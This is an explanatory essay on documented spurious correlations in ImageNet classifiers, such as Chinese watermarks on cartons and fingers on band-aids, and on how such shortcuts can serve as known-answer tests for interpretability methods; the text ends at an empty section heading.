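# Known spurious correlations in ImageNet as tests of interpretability methods

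## What a shortcut is and why it can test an interpretability method

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a photograph. Sometimes it gets the right name by relying on a shortcut, which is something else in the picture, such as the scenery behind an animal, a line of text across a corner, or the hand holding an object. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, but they usually have no way to check their results. They can check them when a classifier's dependence on a shortcut is already documented, because they then know at least one thing a good method should find. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, is a good place to look for such cases because of how its makers gathered the pictures.

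### The ImageNet task and two kinds of network

ImageNet-1k is the part of ImageNet that an annual competition used from 2012 on. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They searched for the name of each class, with synonyms and translations, on several image search engines, then paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture contained the object. The labels are good, with five errors found when the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand. But the workers confirmed only that the object was present, so the dataset also includes whatever else tended to appear with it in the search results.

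Each image carries one label, and the classification task gives a program full credit for naming the object without locating it. In the average class, a single object fills 35.8 percent of the image, so most of the image can show other things. In 2011 the organisers added a second task, in which a program must also draw a box around the object, to test whether algorithms learn what the object itself looks like or what usually surrounds it.

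Two network designs matter for what follows. Both end in 1,000 numbers, one score per class, and the highest score is the prediction.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over the image. A filter covers a few pixels at a time and does the same sum at every position, so it can respond to an edge wherever the edge happens to lie. The next layer applies its own filters to the results, and after dozens of layers the filters respond to large and complicated patterns. In ResNet-50, the CNN that Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, took apart, all this comes down to 2,048 numbers just before the end. Call them r₁ to r₂₀₄₈. The last layer gives each one a learned weight for each class and adds up:

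score for class i = wᵢ,₁ r₁ + wᵢ,₂ r₂ + … + wᵢ,₂₀₄₈ r₂₀₄₈ + a constant

If one of the 2,048 numbers rises whenever fingers are in view and has a large weight for some class, fingers push up the score for that class.

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, begins by cutting the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" size), adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and puts one extra vector at the front of the row. This extra vector, the class token, corresponds to no part of the image. It serves as the place where information about the whole picture collects. Then come the layers, 12 in the Base size, each with two steps. An attention step moves information between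 vectors, and a small network called an MLP processes each vector on its own. Leaving out a rescaling of the inputs, and writing z for the vectors, a layer computes

z′ = z + attention(z), and then z″ = z′ + MLP(z′).

Each step adds its output to what was there before. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, a linear layer computes the 1,000 scores from the class token alone.

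In a vision transformer, attention can link any two patches, however far apart, so a watermark in a corner can affect the class token from the first layer on. In a CNN, the watermark's influence has to spread through many local steps. Neither design has a component that separates the object from its surroundings. Training adjusts the weights to give the correct class a high score, so the model can learn to rely on any pattern that helps raise that score.

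### Core features, spurious features, shortcuts

Singla and Feizi call a visual feature *core* for a class if it is always part of the object that the label names, and *spurious* if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it. For example, fingers are a spurious feature for the class "band aid" because they often appear in the photograph but are not part of the band-aid. When Singla and Feizi added a small amount of random noise to the finger regions of 65 band-aid images, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 on those images fell by 41.54 percentage points, or 27 images. Accuracy on the class "space bar" fell slightly more when they added noise to the neighbouring keys.

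Five crowd workers looked at each highlighted region and judged whether it belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority answer decided whether the feature counted as core or spurious. This distinction depends on human judgement about what a class label covers, so some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, the workers marked the vase on a potter's wheel as spurious, which is right if the label means only the wheel, but a little pedantic otherwise.

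A classifier may or may not use a spurious feature. *Reliance* is the causal effect of a feature on a classifier's output, which researchers measure by changing the feature and observing the output. A *shortcut* is a spurious feature on which a given classifier relies. Fingers are spurious for "band aid" regardless of the network, but they are a shortcut only for networks whose scores depend on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions another case involving fingers, in which image models identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The next section discusses how much evidence it takes for a reliance to count as known.

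Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was reacting to a tiny, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head when the count reached the right number. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 89 percent of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he could not. When Pfungst asked for three plus four but held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name to classifiers that give right answers for the wrong reasons, and stressed that accuracy on a test set does not expose the problem. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, they contain the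 same cue.

### The missing answer key

For most predictions of most networks, nobody can tell whether an interpretability method's explanation is correct, because nobody knows what the network used to make the prediction. For example, a heatmap that highlights the dog's face in a photograph of a beagle looks sensible but could still be wrong.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) describes how researchers have evaluated explanations without knowing the correct one. Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Researchers usually score an explanation by how well it reproduces the model's output, but two explanations can score about equally well and still give incompatible accounts of how the model produced that output. The paper cites a review that counted more than 400 metrics for judging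 explanations, which suggests that nobody has found a satisfactory one.

They also separate two meanings of the "true" explanation. One is whatever makes the label correct in the world, which for "band aid" is the plaster. The other is whatever influences this model's prediction, which may be the finger. An interpretability method has to identify the second. A person glancing at a heatmap will tend to judge it against the first, and so will be inclined to accept a map that highlights the plaster and doubt one that highlights the finger, even when the finger is what influenced the prediction.

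In principle one can find out what influences a prediction by taking things away. If f(x) is the model's score for image x, the importance of a part S is

g = f(x) − f(x without S).

An image "without S" is hard to produce. Removing a finger from a photograph means putting something in its place, and a grey patch or a smear of noise may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Some of the drop in score may then come from the patch rather than the loss of the finger. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by using synthetic data, in which a part such as a bird's wings can be removed cleanly, and they found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. But a method might do well on drawn birds and badly on a network trained on a million photographs from the web, or the reverse.

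A documented ImageNet shortcut is a compromise between the two. The images are natural, people use the network in practice, and careful experiments have established whether it relies on one particular feature. Checking whether an interpretability method reports that feature is a *known-answer test*. Because the known answer covers only that feature, such as the fingers, and not everything else that affects the score, the test can expose a faulty method but cannot fully validate one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models, judging attribution scores against the measured effects of interventions on a model.

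### What the methods report

The methods answer different questions, which matters when it comes to marking them. The band-aid classifier will do as an example.

An *attribution map* is a heatmap of how much each pixel or patch contributed to one prediction. It shows where in the image the evidence is, so a good one should highlight the finger, but it will not show whether the model relied on the colour of the skin or the shape of the fingertip.

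A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations to predict whether some property, such as a finger in view, is present. If the probe succeeds, the activations encode the property. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations, not causes, so the network may encode fingers without using them.

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the direction in activation space that separates images with a chosen concept from images without it. Researchers can check whether a small step along the CAV for "finger" raises the model's score for "band aid". This gives better evidence than a probe does about whether the model uses the concept.

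To find a shortcut based on fingers with probes or concept vectors, a researcher must first think to look for fingers. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can be trained without choosing a concept in advance. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that single dictionary entries will not. One such direction together with its activation is a *latent*, and ideally one latent would represent fingers. A *circuit* is a small set of internal components and connections that accounts for a given output. Researchers support a claim about a circuit largely by *ablation*, which means removing a component or setting it to a neutral value and measuring what changes. They use both SAEs and circuit analysis to try to identify the component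 that carries the shortcut.

Current interpretability methods are not reliable enough to use without testing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for them, and notes that SAEs often find nothing on data unlike the training data.

### Four outcomes

A known-answer test can end in four ways.

| | The network uses the feature | The network does not use it |
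|---|---|---|
| **The method reports it** | hit | false alarm |
| **The method does not report it** | miss | correct rejection |

Lapuschkin and colleagues supply examples of three of them, from PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a small source tag, and the tags are distinctive of horse pictures. The team computed heatmaps for two classifiers. For the first, of an older type that is not a deep network, the heatmap concentrated on the tag. Cutting the tag out weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". That is a hit. For the second, a deep network, the heatmap lay on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag left the prediction virtually unchanged: a correct rejection. (Strictly, the heatmaps came first here and the experiments second, so this was a discovery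 with a confirmation attached.)

The same deep network had its own shortcut. The researchers' software padded the borders of pictures to make them square, and the network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The team looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. An automatic comparison of the heatmaps later revealed it, so the information was in the heatmaps and the people reading them had overlooked it.

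Interpretability methods sometimes miss a shortcut because of their own limitations. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a shortcut by adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep, but not to the test images. The model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, could not show the cause of one of these mistakes because the square was not in the test image.

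With the horse classifiers, a probe for the source tag might well succeed on the deep network because the tag is plainly visible in the image. Taking that success as proof that the network uses the tag would be a false alarm.

This is why a hit on its own proves little. A method that reported every feature in every image would never miss a shortcut. Suppose a network uses 10 of 100 candidate cues, and a method reports 90 percent of the used cues and 30 percent of the unused ones. It will report 9 cues the network uses and 27 it does not, so only a quarter of its reports will be correct. A fair test therefore needs cases where experiments found no reliance on a cue, as with the deep network and the tag. Researchers publish such cases less readily than striking shortcuts.

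A shortcut is also easier to find when you already know what it is. When Pfungst held up number cards, Hans tapped the right number 98 percent of the time if the questioner knew what was on the card, and 8 percent if nobody present did. A researcher who has read about the fingers can, in good faith, keep trying layers, settings and example images until fingers appear. In a *blind test*, the person or program applying the method has no information about which shortcut is there to find.

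## When a classifier's reliance on a shortcut counts as known

People mean several different things when they write that a network "uses" a watermark or a bird feeder. A shortcut used to test an interpretability method should meet a high standard of evidence. Someone should have changed the cue in images fed to the same network that the test will use, and the class score should have moved by more than it does after a comparable but irrelevant change. Some of the evidence that people cite for shortcuts is weaker than that.

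### Correlation, encoding, reliance, sufficiency

Take hummingbirds. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, checked ImageNet's training images of the class and found a bird feeder in 15 percent of them. Four different claims about the feeder might then be true:

- *Correlation*: feeders appear more often in photographs labelled "hummingbird" than in other photographs.
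- *Encoding*: the network's activations differ in a readable way depending on whether a feeder is in view.
- *Reliance*: taking the feeder out of a photograph lowers the network's score for "hummingbird".
- *Sufficiency*: the network labels a feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird.

A cue that is sufficient for a label must affect the score, so the classifier relies on it. A cue can affect the score only by changing activations, so any cue the classifier relies on is also encoded. But a classifier can encode a cue without relying on it, and it can rely on a cue that is not sufficient for the label. A cue can also correlate with a label without being encoded, relied on or sufficient.

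Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) show in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that a correlation in the training data does not guarantee that a network will rely on it. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. For each network, they picked one digit and gave 20 percent of its training images a distinctive colour, leaving all other images white. Then they coloured every validation image. The networks are right 98 to 99 percent of the time on white digits, but on coloured ones the networks for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9 fell below 30 percent and strongly tended to answer with the digit that had been coloured in training. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned to associate the colour with the digit, though the correlation was just as strong in their training data.

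Inspecting the dataset, for example by counting feeders, also can't establish which feature will keep predicting the label when conditions change. Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two causal accounts can fit the same data equally well and disagree about this.

The difference between encoding a cue and relying on it is harder to see, because both concern the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, first confirm reliance by removing the cue from an image and checking that the class score drops. They then run the network on both versions of the image and, at one layer, copy the activations at the cue's position from the version without the cue into the version with it. This undoes most of the cue's effect on the score in early layers, but little of it in late layers. A researcher could therefore find a clear trace of the cue at its position in a late layer and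 be unable to change the prediction by editing the activations there.

A classifier's score can drop a long way without changing the label, so an experimenter who records only labels may miss its reliance on a shortcut. In an invented example based on the simplified linear classifier that Alavi analyses, the object contributes 5 points towards the correct class, and the background and a nearby object contribute 3 points each. If either of these two cues favours the wrong class, it subtracts 3 points instead. When all three favour the correct class, the total is 11. If only one cue favours the wrong class, the total is 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 and the label stays correct. If both do, the total is 5 − 3 − 3 = −1 and the label is wrong. An experimenter who flipped one cue at a time and recorded only labels would wrongly conclude that the classifier used neither, but recording the scores would reveal the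 fall from 11 to 5.

### Adding the cue

For watermarks, the easiest intervention to do well is adding one. Anders and colleagues note that an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it, so removing one means guessing what was there.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this intervention into a number, the *spurious score*. Take a cue c and the class j that goes with it, and keep only images that lack the cue and that the model does not already assign to j. The score is the probability that adding the cue changes the prediction to j:

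SC(c, j) = P( model predicts j on x with c added | model does not predict j on x )

In an invented example, a network labels 3 of 1,000 photographs "carton". Pasting a watermark onto each of the other 997 makes it label 177 of them "carton", so the spurious score is 177/997, or 0.178.

Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested. These thresholds suited their purpose because they were deliberately training models to be clear cases of each kind. The invented network would fit neither category, but it does depend on the watermark, since 177 photographs of other things were reclassified as cartons when only the watermark changed. A network trained on ordinary photographs has learned many cues, and the watermark has to outweigh the others in the picture. A natural shortcut is therefore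 usually only a partial cause of the prediction, and a test that admits only cues with scores above 0.85 would exclude most natural shortcuts.

The spurious score also omits cases where the watermark raised the score for "carton" without bringing it to first place, as it may have done in the other 820 images. And it covers only images that the network originally classified as something other than a carton, so it doesn't measure the watermark's effect on photographs of real cartons, which can differ considerably between networks.

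Any edit to an image can disturb a network, so the experiment needs a control. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) added a watermark to every ImageNet validation image to make a test set called ImageNet-W. On this set, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 percentage points, and its average probability for "carton" rose by 7.56 points. The two figures are in slightly different units, but the gap suggests that many of the new errors were classes other than "carton", perhaps because writing across the middle of a photograph covers part of the object. Only the rise in the probability of "carton" is evidence that the network uses the watermark as a shortcut for that class.

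Alavi recommends a placebo that uses the same operation as the test. Someone testing a background swap should compare it with a swap to another background of the same type. For a watermark, the placebo would be a translucent band of the same size with no writing on it. If adding the band changed the classifier's prediction to carton for 2 of the 997 photographs, and adding the watermark did so for 177, that would be strong evidence that the classifier relies on the writing.

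### Removing or swapping the cue

To find out whether the network needed the feeder in a particular photograph of a hummingbird, you have to remove the feeder from that photograph. Adding a feeder to a photograph of a car does not tell you this. But removing the feeder may also alter the bird. Alavi calls it a *false accept* when an automatic checker passes an edited image even though the edit changed the object.

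A moderate number of bad edits does not ruin the experiment if someone counts them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a researcher repaints the background in 1,000 images and the classifier's label changes in 300. The researcher finds on inspection that 100 of the edits damaged the object. Even if all 100 are among the 300, the label still changed in 200 of the 900 sound edits, or 22 percent.

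Replacing an image's background with one from another photograph avoids grey patches and smears, which don't appear in the network's training images. The ImageNet-9 test images include a suitable control, because they let researchers compare new backgrounds from the same class with new backgrounds from random classes.

### Putting noise on the region

Noise leaves the cue where it is and makes it harder to read. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used it to compare objects with backgrounds on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in which crowd workers had outlined the object. They added random noise to the pixels inside the outline, measured accuracy, and then did the same for the pixels outside it. Write A_fg for the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), A_bg for the accuracy with noise on the background,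 and M for the average of the two. The *relative foreground sensitivity* is

RFS = (A_bg − A_fg) / (2 × min(M, 1 − M)).

The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies whose average is M, so RFS ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background.

The denominator matters because networks differ in how well they cope with noise of any kind. Suppose one network's accuracy is 0.9 with a noisy background and 0.7 with a noisy object, while another's is 0.6 and 0.4. The gap is 0.2 for both. The first network's average accuracy is 0.8, so its gap could be at most 0.4, and its RFS is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The second network's average is 0.5, so its gap could be as large as 1, and its RFS is 0.2/1 = 0.2. Moayeri and colleagues also compute RFS for single images, using the probability of the correct class in place of accuracy.

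RFS compares the whole foreground with the whole background, so it cannot show which feature a network relies on. A network with an RFS of 0.5 may still rely on water to recognise ships, and one with an RFS of −0.2 depends heavily on something unidentified in the background. The result can also depend on how much noise the experimenter adds. Moayeri and colleagues used seven noise levels. As the noise increased, RFS rose for vision transformers and stayed mostly stable for ResNets. At low levels the transformers sometimes had the lower RFS, so an experimenter who used only one level could have ranked either design higher.

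Singla and Feizi's band-aid experiment was also a noise test. It is good evidence that the network relied on fingers, but adding noise to the fingers cannot show whether they are enough on their own for the network to classify a bare hand as a band-aid.

### Showing the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues care most about sufficiency. They call a spurious feature *harmful* if it triggers the class when the object is absent. They object to the usual ways of removing the object, because masking out the exact shape of a hummingbird leaves a hole with the bird's outline. Covering the bird with a rectangle avoids that but may hide much of the scene.

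The Spurious ImageNet test set contains real pictures from large photo collections that show the cue without the object, such as feeders without hummingbirds and graffiti without freight cars. When several networks label an unedited photograph of a feeder "hummingbird", the error cannot be an artefact of image editing.

The experiment has no matched pairs of images, however. A photograph of a feeder also shows a garden, and nothing in the experiment holds the garden fixed. Neuhaus and colleagues also kept an image for the test set only if at least two of four chosen classifiers gave it the class in question. The test set can therefore show that such mistakes happen, but the error rate on it doesn't measure how often a network mislabels feeders in general.

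### Planted shortcuts and natural ones

Many researchers avoid these difficulties by planting the shortcut themselves. They then know exactly what the cue is and where it sits in each image, and they can train a second network without it to check for false alarms. Whether the results carry over to natural shortcuts depends a lot on how they planted the shortcut.

Anders and colleagues compared two ways of planting a shortcut in CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes. First, they added a 3-by-3-pixel patch to 25 percent of the "airplane" images and kept the labels unchanged. This resembles a natural shortcut, since the patch is an extra clue alongside a real airplane. Second, they added the patch to 10 percent of all training images and changed those images' labels to "airplane". This is a *backdoor*, a kind of tampering an attacker might use, and it teaches the network to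 classify an image with the patch as an airplane even if it shows a frog.

They trained a simple convolutional network on each version and tried to find the patched images by outlier detection on the activations. Among the images labelled "airplane", the method takes each image's activations a(x), subtracts their mean, finds the direction v along which the results vary most, and gives each image the score

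((a(x) − mean) · v)².

A high score marks an image as unusual. The ranking's AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor, a perfect separation, but barely above 0.5 for the natural-style shortcut.

Their explanation is that in a backdoored image only the patch points to the label, and it has to outweigh everything that points elsewhere. In the natural-style version, the airplane itself supports the label, and the network could classify the image without the patch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, so relabelling 10 percent of them means that roughly half of the "airplanes" in the backdoored set were pictures of something else, and the outlier detector only had to separate frogs and trucks from airplanes. In the natural-style set, it had to find 1,250 ordinary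 airplanes that differed from the rest by nine pixels.

The two networks may have differed in how much they used the patch, so a spurious score for each would help to interpret the result. If the second network had hardly learned the patch, there was little for any method to find. Both networks also had low accuracy on clean images, at 49.1 percent (natural-style) and 46.6 percent (backdoor).

A method that detects backdoors may still miss the watermark on cartons. Planted shortcuts tend to be too strong even when the labels are unchanged. In UrbanCars, a set of composite car pictures that Li and colleagues built, 95 percent of the cars in each class appear on the matching background, whereas feeders appear in 15 percent of the hummingbird pictures. Failing a planted test is much more informative than passing one, because a method that misses a cue with a spurious score above 0.85 is unlikely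 to detect one with a score of 0.178. A planted test would be a better substitute if it kept the labels, put the cue in a minority of the class's images, and measured the classifier's reliance on the cue after training. That measurement is needed because a network may barely learn the planted cue, as happened with two of the ten networks in the coloured-digit experiment.

### Who decides that a cue is spurious?

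The judgment about the potter's wheel was debatable, and critics can fairly say that calling any feature a "known shortcut" involves a similar judgment. Neuhaus and colleagues treat a jet of water as a spurious feature that fireboats share with fountains, but a jet of water is nearly essential to a fountain. Their second labeller disagreed with some of the first one's choices, which cut the list of spurious features from 337 to 322.

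I do not think this weakens known-answer tests much, because reliance on a cue can be measured without deciding whether the cue is a shortcut. If removing eucalyptus leaves lowers the score for "koala", an interpretability method should report the leaves, whether or not it is reasonable to recognise koalas that way. The decision does matter for claims that a method finds a given percentage of all shortcuts.

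A more serious problem is that the cue may be misnamed. When Neuhaus and colleagues searched for images that strongly activated their "bird feeder" component, many of the results showed red flowers, which parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate. So the network may respond to something like red petals, including the imitation ones on feeders. A method that reported "red flowers" would then be closer to the truth than the expected answer, "bird feeder", but strict scoring would count it as wrong. The remedy is to test the network on feeders of other colours and on flowers without feeders before deciding what the expected answer should be.

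### Shortcuts that interpretability methods discovered

Researchers often found these shortcuts with the same kind of method they now want to test. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits SpRAy with discovering that VGG-16, an older convolutional network, uses Chinese watermarks to recognise cartons. SpRAy compares heatmaps automatically, and Lapuschkin and colleagues had used it on the aeroplane padding. If heatmaps were the only evidence that the network uses the watermark, it would be circular to credit them with detecting it.

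Heatmaps are not the only evidence that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Li and colleagues pasted a watermark onto photographs and recorded the network's outputs, and their result does not depend on any heatmap being correct. Once an independent intervention has confirmed a shortcut, it does not matter how someone came to suspect it. A second heatmap is no substitute for the intervention. Moayeri and colleagues found that Grad-CAM heatmaps overlapped with the object to a similar degree across models whose relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) differed widely.

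Interventions cannot remove a second kind of circularity, because they can confirm that the shortcuts on a list are real but cannot reveal the ones missing from it. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for shortcuts among directions in activation space. They took the 2,048 numbers before the last layer of a ResNet-50, multiplied each by its weight for a class, and found the directions along which these products varied most across the class's training images. Singla and Feizi had instead examined the five most important single numbers for each class. On the same network, the search over directions found the feeder as a shortcut for the hummingbird class, and the search over single numbers did not.

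A list compiled from directions will contain shortcuts that lie along a direction. Concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders have an advantage on such a list because they also represent concepts as directions. Lists compiled from heatmaps also miss some shortcuts. In the digit experiment, the network for 8 often mistook coloured digits for 8s, but clustering the heatmaps did not reveal this.

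We can reduce this bias, but not remove it, by testing a method on a different network from the one in which the shortcut was found, and by including shortcuts that people suspected from looking at the photographs, such as scenery. On the list of Neuhaus and colleagues, I would still trust a comparison between two direction-based methods more than a comparison between a direction-based method and a heatmap.

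### The same shortcut in another network

Researchers found many of the documented shortcuts in VGG-16 or a ResNet-50, but much current interpretability work is on vision transformers. *Mark My Words* (2023) gives some support for assuming that a shortcut found in one network is also present in others. It reports sensitivity to Chinese watermarks in all the networks it studied, and in many classes besides "carton".

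But the effect varies a great deal in both size and form, as Li and colleagues found when they measured it in three networks trained only on ImageNet-1k.

| Effect of adding the watermark (percentage points) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average probability of "carton", all images | 7.56 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| Rise in accuracy on real cartons | 40 | 34 | 34 |

In the two transformers, the watermark helps with real cartons nearly as much as it does in the ResNet, but it is six to nine times weaker at making the network classify other images as cartons. If an interpretability method applied to ViT-L/16 does not report the watermark on a watermarked photograph of a beagle, it is probably right in most such cases, even though the ResNet result would suggest a miss. Omitting the watermark would be a real failure if the photograph showed a carton.

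Even two networks with the same architecture can differ in relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). Moayeri and colleagues found much lower RFS in DeiTs than in ordinary ViTs. DeiTs are vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k, using heavily altered copies of the images, while the ViTs had trained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

Neuhaus and colleagues used AUC to measure how well a network's predicted probability for a class separates real test images of the class from images of the cue alone. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over 100 classes, the AUC was 0.630 for the robust ResNet-50 in which they had found the shortcuts, 0.850 for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1k, and 0.917 for a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Part of the transformers' lead may come from the choice of images, because all four classifiers that helped to select them were convolutional, so the set consists of images that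 fooled convolutional networks.

Remeasuring a network's reliance on a cue takes little work when the cue can be pasted onto images. For a watermark, it takes a few thousand images with the watermark, the same images with a placebo, and one pass of the network over each. If the transformer does not use the watermark, it can still serve as one of the few test cases in which a good method should find no reliance on the watermark.

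## Watermarks and text

The best-documented shortcut in ImageNet is the watermark on carton images. Many of the training photographs labelled "carton" have a line of Chinese characters across the middle. Li and colleagues report that the characters give the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. A second, smaller mark often appears in the lower right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* describes it as either a domain name or a timestamp.

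Li and colleagues conjecture that the watermark reflects a real correlation among pictures on the web. This is plausible because a translated search for cardboard boxes would probably return many suppliers' product photographs, and the crowd workers had no reason to reject a picture of a carton with a factory's name across it.

None of the 50 validation photographs of cartons has the watermark. If a tenth of the training photographs had it, a random draw of 50 would miss it only about once in 200 tries. So either fewer than a tenth of the training photographs have it, or the validation photographs came from a somewhat different source. A ResNet-50 classifies 48 percent of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76 percent across all classes, and Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to the missing watermark.

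### ImageNet-W and its two gaps

To build ImageNet-W, Li and colleagues wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times across the middle of every validation image, in half-transparent white. On an image 224 pixels wide, the six characters span nearly the full width. The team mainly used two measures:

IN-W Gap = accuracy on ImageNet-W − accuracy on the original validation images

Carton Gap = accuracy on cartons with the watermark − accuracy on the same cartons without it

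Adding the watermark lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, an IN-W Gap of −26.7 points. Its Carton Gap is +40 points, because it recognises 24 of the 50 cartons without the watermark and 44 with it. Without the watermark, the network labels some of these cartons "cradle", "printer" or "modem".

| Network | Training images | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Rise in probability of "carton" on real cartons |
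|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | −26.7 | +40 | 42.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-1k | −8.7 | +34 | 34.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1k | −6.2 | +34 | 32.6 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1k | −3.5 | +30 | 29.6 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, new last layer only | 3.6 billion from Instagram | −4.9 | +8 | 12.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's own collection | −4.4 | +12 | 1.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | −4.9 | +12 | 13.8 |
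| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion | −3.6 | +16 | 12.0 |

(All gaps and rises are in percentage points. MAE is a way of training in which the network first learns to fill in hidden patches of images.)

The MAE network is much larger and more accurate than the ResNet-50. It loses few points overall, but the watermark still helps it with 15 of the 50 cartons. More training data seems to help more than a better design.

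CLIP networks learn from photographs paired with captions, and they classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. The ones in the table were not trained on ImageNet's labels, so any Carton Gap in them is surprising. Li and colleagues suggest that the web-scale training data also contain watermarked cartons, and they found examples in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The evidence is weaker than for the ResNet, though. A gap of +12 is only six photographs. When the team repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a later test set with ten cartons, the ResNet-50 gained seven and the two ViT-L/14 CLIP networks gained none. The average probability of "carton" on those ten did rise, by 9.4 points for the network trained on LAION and by 4.2 points for OpenAI's. The LAION network probably does use the watermark a little, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI's does.

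Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content, and that the effect is stronger when the characters have complex shapes like those on the training cartons. When they tried other writing on the ResNet-50, Korean gave a Carton Gap of +34, the Chinese numerals from one to six +22, Japanese +18, the English word "shortcut" +8, and Arabic +4. So "text" is too broad an answer for an interpretability method to give here, and something like "dense strokes that resemble Chinese characters" would be closer.

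These variants also help to explain why so many of the ResNet-50's new errors are predictions of classes other than "carton". The English word lowers the network's accuracy by only 6.4 points, a quarter of the drop caused by the original watermark, so covering part of the object doesn't fully explain them. The Chinese characters have more strokes and so cover more pixels, but that can hardly account for the whole difference. Much of the rest is most likely due to Chinese characters also raising the scores of other classes.

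### Other classes that respond to Chinese characters

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne looked for those classes. They started with 998 ImageNet photographs, after discarding two that already had Chinese watermarks. They made four copies of each, adding a string of seven random Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits at a random position. Then they ran the originals and copies through 20 networks, from AlexNet (2012) to two vision transformers.

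For each class output, they computed an AUC for how well its score separates marked images from unmarked ones. An AUC near 0 also shows sensitivity, because it means that the writing reliably lowers the score, so they used the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC.

Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. Besides "carton", the classes that responded include "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has an obvious connection with writing. The scores of some other classes reliably fell when Chinese characters appeared. In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, as many as 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive.

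The photographs differ only in the writing, so this is evidence from an intervention. But the 285 sensitive outputs are not necessarily shortcuts. AUC compares the shift in a class's score with how much that score varies from image to image, and it ignores the scores of competing classes. For example, if the score for "apron" varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and writing adds 1 to it, the AUC is about 0.76. If the correct class usually scores 15, that increase is far too small to make the network predict "apron". A network's probabilities also depend only on the differences between its scores, so if the writing raised all 1,000 scores by the same amount, every output might count as sensitive while every prediction stayed the same.

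The study shows that Chinese characters affect the scores for "broom" and "apron", but not how often they change the label. A "Broom Gap" would be easy to measure. Counting the Chinese watermarks in the training photographs of brooms would also help, because a class can respond to a cue that its own training images lack. For example, the score for "broom" might rise only because the network represents thin dark strokes in much the same way as bristles.

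The sensitivity also carries over to new classifiers. People often freeze a network trained on ImageNet and train only a new last layer for their own task. When the team did this with a DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 object categories, some of the new outputs also responded to Chinese characters. The frozen network passes about 2,200 numbers to the last layer. Leaving out the 0.5 percent most sensitive to Chinese characters, or about 11 numbers, reduced the response considerably, and leaving out 10 percent had no significant effect on accuracy.

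### Marks seen in the training images

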